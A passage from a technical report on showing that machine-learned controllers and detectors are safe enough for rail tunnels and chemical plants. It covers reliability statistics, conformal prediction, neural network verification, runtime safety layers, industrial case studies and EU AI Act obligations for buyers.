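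The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief about the system's reliability. For conventional software, that belief can rest on a disciplined development process, but this part of the argument fails for trained models. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions experience with similar earlier systems as another basis. That basis is also weak if, as D'Amour and colleagues found, models trained identically except for the random seed behave differently under stress.

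Bayesian methods can also forecast the near future, which may be more useful to an operator than the long-run failure rate. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after $T$ failure-free hours the probability of $t$ more is $T/(T+t)$. After a failure-free year, the chance of another is only 50%, but the chance of three and a half more failure-free days is 99%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst-case forecast across a collection of starting beliefs, so the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

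Bishop and colleagues use such forecasts to plan a staged launch of autonomous vehicles, an approach they call "confidence bootstrapping". A few vehicles run first, and the fleet grows only as the forecast improves. A metro could do the same, one station at a time. This limits the harm from an early failure, but demonstrating that the model meets SIL 4 still takes as many hours.

### A threshold with a guarantee

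Conformal prediction attaches a chosen error rate to a model's output, using labelled examples that the supplier kept out of training. Suppose testers stage 999 encounters and record the tunnel-camera model's "person present" score for each. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and the system then reports "not clear" whenever a score reaches it. If the next trespasser comes from the same population as the 999, the probability of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

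The method works for any model without looking inside it. A poor model gets the same guarantee, but its threshold will be so low that it keeps stopping trains unnecessarily.

In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied conformal prediction to pictures taken from a train driver's position. Their method enlarges the box the model draws around a signal enough to meet a preset probability of success. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), they add a variant that limits the average size of an error, measured by a loss function the engineer chooses.

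Conformal prediction also needs many examples to bound the rate of rare failures. With $n$ encounters, the lowest limit it can guarantee on the miss rate is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of one in 100,000 needs 99,999 encounters. That is fewer than the 300,000 above only because the guarantee holds on average rather than with 95% confidence.

The miss rate is an average over everyone the system should detect. If one trespasser in twenty is a child, a system that misses 20% of children and no adults still meets a 1% limit. A buyer can ask for a separate threshold or guarantee for each group that matters, but the supplier then needs enough examples of each.

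### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample. If it can do neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

Many networks consist of units that output a weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network that computes

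$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

and suppose the claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. A verifier first bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the sum might reach 2, which settles nothing. The verifier then splits the range at zero. In each half one of the units outputs zero, so $y$ can't exceed 1, and this proves the claim for infinitely many values of $x$. The leading tools work in a similar way, alternating between bounds and splits. Every unit can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow explosively.

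The best-known example of neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Researchers wrote ten rules for the networks, which make 186 checks in total. One such rule might be that a network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving that the rule held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. Sampling can't prove that a rule holds, because testing 100 values for each of the five inputs takes 10 billion runs and still leaves gaps between the values.

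The field of neural network verification is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and eleven took part in 2026. The table shows the 2026 winner's results on some of the tasks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
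| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, small camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Road signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet16, a standard image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

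A network's size alone doesn't determine whether verification succeeds. The winner answered every question about the largest network but proved nothing about road-sign networks roughly a hundredth of its size. A buyer therefore can't conclude much from a supplier's claim to have "verified a network with 138 million parameters" without knowing what the questions were.

Suppliers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition, built to withstand changes of 8 levels out of 255 per pixel, classified 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The verifier could confirm a correct and stable answer for 35%.

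### Pixels and pedestrians

Most proofs about camera systems cover one picture and slight variations of it. For a tunnel picture that shows a crouching person, the verifier would check whether changing each pixel by at most one brightness level could turn "not clear" into "clear". This covers a vast number of pictures, but they all show the same person crouching in the same place in the same light. If the person moves half a metre, many pixels change by far more than one level, from dark wall to pale jacket, and the proof no longer applies.

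The camera-movement tasks come closer to a physical question, but they cover only shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. The draft operating domain for the tunnel allows camera movement of up to 2 cm, about 2,000 times as far.

Proving that a model detects pedestrians would require a mathematical description of every picture that shows a person on the track, which nobody can write. A proof about pixel changes shows only that the model's answer stays the same under those changes. If the model wrongly answers "clear" for the original picture, the proof guarantees the same mistake for every altered picture it covers.

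Researchers have tried joining the camera model to a second network that generates pictures, so that a verifier can check claims about distances instead of pixels. In one competition task, the generator produces a picture of a car at a given distance, and four other numbers set the surroundings. The winning tool settled 20 of 21 such claims, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so somebody still has to show that these include real scenes.

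### Errors in the proof itself

A verifier usually assumes that the network computes with exact arithmetic, but the installed computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one version of the reference software to decide borderline counterexamples, and they acknowledge that the outcome in such cases can change with the details of execution. A buyer should therefore ask for proofs with some margin, for example that the pressure stays below 2.35 bar if the real limit is 2.4 bar.

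Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case, and a new program had 955, partly because of a late bug. The runner-up had none, but its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool, so an assessor who judges software by its development process might find it hard to accept. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, a buyer can ask for the same result from two unrelated verifiers.

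### Proofs for a plant controller

Formal proof suits the plant controller better than the camera. The controller may have only a few dozen measurements as inputs, and an engineer can state its rules in physical terms. One possible rule, from the earlier discussion of specifications, is that higher pressure must never lead to more heating. The competition's new question format can express such rules because it can apply one network to two inputs and compare the outputs. The winner found proofs for all 194 questions in a set that included similar rules for networks in database and video systems.

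To prove that the vessel stays safe over an hour of commands, the verifier needs a model of how the plant responds as well as a rule about single commands. The drone task includes such a model, a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, and its 68 stability proofs hold only for that network. In a chemical plant, deposits in a heat exchanger slowly change how the vessel responds to cooling, so a proof based on a clean exchanger gradually stops applying to the real one. A process engineer therefore has to approve the plant model and specify how far the real vessel may drift from it before the proof no longer applies.

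## Can a conventional safety layer reduce what the model must prove?

A conventional safety layer can greatly reduce what the buyer must prove about the plant controller, but it can do little for the tunnel-camera model. A gauge can measure the pressure in a vessel and an engineer can write down its limit, so a small conventional program can take control away from a learned controller before it does harm. The buyer then has to prove that the small program works, which the methods of IEC 61508 allow, and needs much less proof about the model's weights. Nobody has an equally simple way to check that a track is empty when the tunnel-camera model reports "clear".

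### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known version of this design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. In a Simplex system, a complex controller normally runs the process. A backup controller is often less efficient but simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the process and hands control to the backup when the complex controller's actions could lead to an unsafe state.

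*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the complex controller doesn't have to provide any guarantees, so it can be a neural network. In an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the complex controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, takes over from the pilot at the last moment and flies one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with complex functions, covers the wider family of such designs, called runtime assurance.

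Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently after a switch. One false alarm would therefore deprive a plant of the learned controller until somebody reset the system. Their version returns control to the learned controller once the danger has passed, and also retrains that controller while the system runs. A buyer could accept the return of control but reject the retraining, which would replace the frozen model the buyer had tested.

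The backup can be the hard part to build, since it has to be safe from every state in which it might take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes that requirement. The decision module checks each recovery plan the backup proposes, and if a new plan fails, the module uses the last one that passed. The backup can therefore contain errors, but the module has to do more computation in every cycle.

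### The latest moment to take over

For the plant controller, the state that matters most is the pressure $p$ and how fast it is rising, $r$. The relief valve opens at 2.6 bar, and the buyer wants the pressure to stay below 2.4 bar. The backup cuts the heating and opens the cooling valve fully. As with a train's brakes, this takes time to work, so the decision module has to predict the highest pressure the vessel would still reach:

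$$p_{\text{peak}} = p + r d + \tfrac{1}{2} a d^2 + \frac{(r + a d)^2}{2b}$$

Here $d$ is the delay before the cooling takes effect, $a$ is how quickly the worst possible command could speed up the pressure rise during that delay, and $b$ is how quickly full cooling slows the rise. The backup must take over before $p_{\text{peak}}$ reaches 2.4 bar. The table uses invented values of $d$ = 1 minute, $a$ = 0.01 bar/min² and $b$ = 0.005 bar/min².

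| Rise in pressure, bar per minute | Backup must take over by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.385 bar |
| 0.02 | 2.285 bar |
| 0.04 | 2.105 bar |
| 0.06 | 1.845 bar |

A fixed threshold would do this badly. A threshold of 2.3 bar, for example, would trigger too late if the pressure were rising by 0.04 bar per minute and needlessly early if it were steady. At an ordinary pressure of 1.9 bar, the module has to step in as soon as the rise exceeds about 0.056 bar per minute.

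Because of the term with $a$, the buyer does not have to trust the model. The formula assumes that the learned controller gives the worst possible command until the backup takes effect, so it makes no difference whether a bad command comes from poor training, a backdoor or an intruder. The drawback is that the backup must act earlier, at 2.105 bar instead of 2.2 bar when the pressure is rising at 0.04 bar per minute.

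The formula still depends on the plant's actual cooling effect $b$. If deposits in the heat exchanger halve $b$ and nobody updates the module, a backup that takes over at 2.105 bar, with the pressure rising at 0.04 bar per minute, now lets the pressure peak at 2.65 bar, and the relief valve opens. The buyer needs a regular test of the cooling or a deliberately low value of $b$. Checking the cooling is much easier than checking a neural network, but somebody has to do it for as long as the plant runs.

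### Correcting a command instead of switching

A Simplex switch replaces the learned controller completely. Other designs let it keep running and change only the commands that would cause trouble.

| Design | Condition it checks in each cycle | Response if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The backup could still keep the process within its limits if it took over now | The backup takes over |
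| Shield | After this action, at least one safe action will always remain | The shield blocks the action or substitutes a safe one |
| Control barrier function | The process approaches its limit more slowly the closer it gets | The filter makes the smallest sufficient change to the command |
| Predictive safety filter | After this command, some plan stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe | The filter picks the nearest command that has such a plan |

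Shields, which Alshiekh and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018, suit processes with a manageable number of distinct states, such as pumps that are on or off. Control barrier functions suit continuous quantities like pressure. The engineer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is positive when the process is safe, and requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

For the vessel, $h$ can be the distance to the limit, $2.4 - p$. The condition then says that the pressure may rise no faster than $\alpha(2.4 - p)$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 per minute, that is 0.05 bar per minute at 1.9 bar and 0.01 at 2.3 bar. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) describes a filter that turns such a condition into a small optimisation problem:

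$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the learned controller wants and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the one the plant receives. A safe command passes through unchanged.

The valves must also be able to deliver the cooling that the condition requires. At 1.4 bar, the rule above would allow a rise of 0.1 bar per minute, but slowing that rise in time would take twice the cooling the plant has. The engineer therefore has to cap the rise at 0.05 bar per minute at all pressures below 1.9 bar. Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if, from every state in the set, some available command keeps the process inside it. A filter gives a guarantee only if its safe set has this property.

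Work on data-centre cooling suggests that correcting a controller's actions prevents more temperature violations than training alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a study in which a controller first learned by imitation, and a separate step then corrected its actions. This led to far fewer violations than penalising them in the reward.

### What integrity the layer needs

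Suppose the learned controller, left alone, would push the pressure to 2.6 bar every week. With only IEC's relief valve behind it, the vessel would rupture about once in three years. A SIL 1 safety layer between them, made up of its own pressure sensor, its logic, and the devices that cut the heating and open the cooling, would fail dangerously less than once in 11 years when used this often. After such a failure the pressure would soon reach 2.6 bar, and the relief valve fails to open one time in 150. The vessel would then rupture about once in 1,700 years, slightly better than once in 1,500 years with conventional controls.

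The calculation assigns no SIL to the learned controller. The result depends on how often the safety layer fails, so it would be almost the same if the controller misbehaved every hour instead of every week. The calculation assumes that staff shut the controller down the first time the relief valve opens, since otherwise the pressure would return to 2.6 bar every week. It also assumes that the layer and the valve fail independently.

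The buyer can ask for a SIL 1 safety layer with ordinary evidence. The peak-pressure formula takes a few lines of code, and an assessor can trace each line to a requirement. The model stays at usage level C in TR 5469, so it still needs some evidence. Most of that can be about how often the layer has to step in, which can be measured in a few weeks of operation.

### A zone of its own

The calculation fails if one intruder can reach both the model and the layer. Under Part 3-2 of IEC 62443, safety-related equipment should be in separate zones from other equipment, and if the owner can't separate them, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. Putting the layer on the same computer as the model would therefore save a computer but raise the requirements for everything on the shared one.

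Suppose the attacker table in the German railway guideline gives SL 3 for this plant. The safety layer's zone keeps that level. An attack on the learned controller alone has little effect on safety as long as the layer works, so the guideline's one-level deduction lowers the model's zone to SL 2. An intruder in the model's zone could still make the layer trip every day, and an operator who can't tolerate daily trips would require a higher level on availability grounds.

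The choice between a switch and a filter also affects security. A filter has to read every command from the model, so data must flow into the safety zone. A Simplex switch can work without reading the commands because it needs only its own sensor and a relay that selects which controller is connected to the valve. If a buyer chooses a filter, the model could send its command as an analog current, which can't carry malware. The safety layer can report back through a one-way gateway.

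Maintenance can undo the separation between the model and the safety layer. If the supplier's technicians use the same laptop to update the model and configure the layer, anyone who controls that laptop can change both.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The clearest industrial example of a learned controller with conventional protection is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials now owns the column, which used to belong to JSR. Weather kept disturbing the liquid level, and neither ordinary nor more advanced controls could hold it steady, so operators set two valves by hand.

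Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese automation company, reported that the AI controller it supplied ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) from 17 January 2022. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator Yokogawa built from the plant's design data. The two companies checked it against past records, including how it would have responded to earlier problems, and then against live data, with operators typing the valve positions it proposed into the control system themselves. The companies connected it directly only after these checks. The plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and staff had a plan in case the AI system malfunctioned.

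ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it cut steam use and the related CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The two companies measured this themselves by comparing different periods, so differences in weather or production could account for some of the reduction.

The interlocks made the trial acceptable, since its running hours provide little evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a dangerous failure rule out only rates above about one in 280 hours. A whole year without one would still leave open a rate 34 times the SIL 1 limit.

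The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but a buyer who wants to copy this deployment should ask which model file produced which results.

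Plant staff also told Yokogawa that they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, and during the trial several operators phoned to ask whether they should. But normal operation of these valves meant skilled people adjusting them by hand. If the operators lose that skill after some years of watching the AI, this backup weakens without triggering an alarm. Regular days of manual operation would keep the backup working but would use some extra steam.

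### Cooling systems and other plants

In 2018, Google let a learned system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the model ran in the cloud, where its actions were checked against the operators' limits, and how the local control system checked them again before carrying them out. If the model broke a limit, the system moved to a neutral state, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the model to a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings. By Google's own measure, cooling efficiency was at first 12% better than before AI control, and around 30% better nine months later.

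*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better comparison, from two commercial sites. For three months, a learned controller and a conventional one from the building-controls company Trane ran on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, so the test wasn't independent, but its design removes most of the doubts that a before-and-after figure raises.

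That controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its own actions, which the software could guarantee. Another 24 constraints concerned future sensor readings, and the system relied on neural networks to predict whether an action would break them. These predictions aren't a safety layer in the sense used here, because they can be wrong in the same situations as the controller. After both checks, the building's own management system could still change an action before passing it on.

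Luo and colleagues also found that facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable but couldn't list every rule in advance, and that the rules together sometimes left no permitted action. A safety layer therefore only reduces the specification problem to a list of limits. Writing that list is manageable for a vessel with one dangerous pressure but much harder for a plant with hundreds of interacting limits.

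The layer also doesn't make the model useful. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller for a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. If the temperature in a storage tank left its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production, conventional rules took over until it returned. The controller had outperformed those rules in simulation.

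| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real plant: rules | Real plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The real runs lasted only three days and began from different conditions, so the small difference in cost may be chance. The larger shortfall in temperature is harder to attribute to chance, and it appeared even though the team had calibrated the simulator with real data. A buyer who relies on a safety layer still needs a trial on the real plant to find out whether the model is worth having.

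More recent industrial reports give less detail. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several cooperating learned controllers run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's existing safety functions stay in place. At first the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity, but the companies were still evaluating these results. The petrochemical firm Borouge and its supplier Honeywell completed a proof of concept in live production in Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports efficiency gains of up to 20%, which the companies call potential, but doesn't explain what limited the AI.

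Several companies use AI to advise operators without giving it direct control. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators at the German firm's butene plants review each recommendation before acting. In Evonik's own study, the system was associated with 6% less steam per day. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a Honeywell system at a Texas refinery that only warns the control room, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. In both cases the operator is part of the protection, which works as long as the operator has time to think and a reason to doubt the advice.

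Public evidence on power networks is thinner. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes the cooling of data centres and commercial buildings among its real-world cases, but these buildings use the grid's power and don't control the grid. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system with one of the better documented safety layers, though its valve controller has so far only run in the background on 104 units without moving any valves. The layer lets a cooling valve move at most ten percentage points every five minutes. This limit prevents sudden swings, but it would be dangerous in the reaction vessel, where the backup would fail if a closed valve took 50 minutes to open fully.

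### No simple checker for "track clear"

In the tunnel, stopping the train is a simple, well-tested backup, but there is no decision module to trigger it. To catch a false "clear" from the model, that module would have to detect a person on the track, which is the task the model was bought for.

Simple partial checks, such as the sensors and test chart in the draft operating domain, can detect when the camera can't see properly, but not when the model has missed someone in a clear image. A filter like SMIRK's is itself a trained model with its own errors.

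A metro could add a laser scanner that detects any large object. The safety evidence required for the model then depends on how the integrator combines the two. If a train may proceed only when both report "clear", the scanner can meet the full SIL by itself, and a wrong "clear" from the model does no harm unless the scanner also fails. In this arrangement the model can catch small objects that the scanner misses, but it can't reduce the scanner's false alarms. Operators will want fewer of those, because the scanner also stops trains for plastic bags. But if the model may dismiss the scanner's alarms, a wrong dismissal can send a train towards a person, so the model must meet the full SIL.

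As a compromise, an operator could let the model dismiss an alarm only while conventional speed supervision holds the train to walking pace. This gives a person on the track time to move and a dispatcher time to look at the picture. Each false alarm, such as one caused by a plastic bag, would still delay the train by a few minutes, which the operator can weigh against the price of the alternatives.

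The same difficulty appears wherever the danger depends on what other people do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a checker for autonomous vehicles that computes where the vehicle could go next and compares this with the possible positions of another car. The checker assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction for a short time, so although the mathematics is sound, the guarantee no longer holds if the other driver brakes.

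### Shared sensors and unwanted trips

The vessel's layer also depends on the pressure reading. If the learned controller, the layer and the relief function all use one gauge and it sticks at 1.9 bar, none of them will react to a rise in pressure. Separate gauges help, but less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Suppose a gauge sticks dangerously once in a million hours and staff test it every year. The probability that one gauge has failed by the end of the year is about 0.9%, and the probability that two independent gauges have both failed is about 1 in 13,000. If 5% of failures have a common cause, such as the same blocked pipe or calibration mistake, the probability that both have failed is at least 1 in 2,300. Functional-safety engineers call this estimated share the beta factor. Using two different types of gauge on separate pipe connections lowers it. Sensor faults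 do occur in practice, as Luo and colleagues found when temperature sensors drifted in their buildings.

Trips are the other weak point. Suppose the learned controller saves €2,000 a day and each trip costs €30,000 in lost product. If the layer trips more than once every 15 days, the plant loses money, and the shift manager has a strong reason to raise the threshold or bypass the layer. A backup that moves the vessel to a slower but productive setting costs much less per trip than one that shuts it down, so staff are more likely to leave it switched on. The decision module should wait until the process is stable before it hands control back, or the two controllers may alternate every few minutes.

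Limits can also be too strict from the start. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, some were so tight that the conventional controller also broke them, and the researchers and Trane had to correct them. Such corrections are good engineering, but on the night shift they look much like someone defeating a sound limit. The plant can tell the two apart if every change to the layer, including a temporary bypass, needs a second person's approval and an expiry time, and if the layer's log records each trip with the pressure and the command that caused it.

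## What does the law require of buyers and suppliers?

A learned component's legal class depends on the sector as much as on the danger. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main duties only to systems it classes as high-risk. A model that watches the fence of an electricity substation is high-risk, while the metro's tunnel-camera model, which can send a train towards a person, probably isn't. No law described in this section sets a maximum error rate for a model.

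### Water, gas, heating and electricity

Under the Act, the provider is the firm that sells an AI system under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In a typical tender, the supplier or integrator is the provider and the buyer is the deployer.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and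 safety.

*Recital 55*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, narrows the test. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Read literally, this excludes a learned controller that runs a waterworks' pumps, because the pumps can't run without a controller, but includes an extra alarm that monitors the same pumps.

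The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this idea to a system that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges. The page classes that system as high-risk and compares it to an emergency button, because staff can manage the bridge without it. But the page also classes a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although that system runs the process. A recital can't override an article, so the 2026 rule on dangerous failures is the better argument that a pump controller can be high-risk too.

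| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that detect problems but can't intervene |
| Electricity | Cameras that protect the perimeter; anomaly detection that supports decisions on load or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control centre |

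The line between high-risk and other AI is least clear in electricity. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it only adds information to the decisions of an operator who checks the results. Many control-room tools fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance from the high-risk category because it sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that wrong forecasts can affect grid stability. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the critical-infrastructure category.

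A provider can also conclude that a listed use poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. The provider must document that assessment before the sale, and authorities can request it. A buyer who wants to read it has to ask for it in the contract.

### Chemical plants, trains and metros

Chemical production isn't in Annex III, so the plant controller can be high-risk only through product law. It is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. Selling the controller later, as an add-on or a remote service, doesn't avoid the classification.

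The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a similar case, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The system has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Drift, late outputs and misclassification all count as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical, and endangerment means an increase in hazard.

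The supplier of the plant controller could argue that its safety layer makes the danger theoretical, and the earlier rupture calculation for a SIL 1 layer would support that. An authority could reply that the controller still causes the dangerous pressure rises. The draft guidelines don't settle this, predate the July 2026 amendment, and aren't binding. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

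The Act treats main-line rail differently from pressure equipment and lifts. Those products fall under Section A of Annex I, where the Act's duties apply directly. Rail, aviation and cars fall under Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply and each sector's own rules are meant to cover the rest. This keeps a single approval process for trains. An obstacle detector for a main-line train can therefore be legally high-risk even though the Act's duties don't apply directly to its supplier. The European Union expects sector laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course". Meanwhile, member states may allow trials of such systems in real conditions under an agreed test plan.

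Neither route seems to cover metros. The rail law in Section B, Directive (EU) 2016/797, excludes them, and Annex III lists road traffic but not rail. A metro operator that wants the evidence that a waterworks will get by law therefore has to ask for it in the tender.

### What providers and operators must do

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach and maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness, so a safety layer helps meet this duty. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements cover much of what IEC 62443 leaves out, but they set no threshold for compliance.

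For critical-infrastructure uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A CE mark on a model used in a waterworks therefore reflects the provider's own judgement, and the buyer can't assume that an outside laboratory has tested it.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model, tool or component for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Since the 2026 amendment, breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule doesn't apply to open-source components that aren't general-purpose AI models, so an integrator who builds on an open-source object detector can't use the rule to get information about the training data. The buyer isn't a party to the agreement and sees it only if its purchase contract provides for that.

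A buyer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. For example, if a waterworks buys a general anomaly detector and connects it to the pump shutdown, the original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A buyer should check for this restriction before putting a product to a new use.

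Under Article 26, an operator that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, which in a water works includes the readings from its own gauges;
- monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities;
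- keep the logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work.

### Later dates and late standards

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The table also gives the dates of two other laws that affect the same purchases.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities |
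| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for regulated products |

If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A water works could buy an exempt model in 2029 because the first unit was sold in November 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A buyer can't tell from the delivery date which rules apply, so it needs to know when the first unit was sold. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when a redesigned one would be better.

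The European Union postponed the duties partly because the harmonised standards were late. A supplier who follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption of conformity once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Without such standards, each supplier has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy. Where the law lets makers of pressure equipment avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, they may do so for a product with high-risk AI only if such standards or official common specifications also cover the AI requirements.

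### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software whether or not they contain AI, so it would cover both the tunnel-camera model and the computer it runs on. The manufacturer must assess security risks, deliver the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. If a train stays in service for 40 years, the buyer still has to negotiate updates for the remaining years. The manufacturer must also keep a software bill of materials, though this doesn't have to list training data, and give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability.

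The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to spare parts that replace identical components and follow the same specifications, according to the legal text on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. Under this rule, a metro operator could keep replacing its cameras with the same old design for years.

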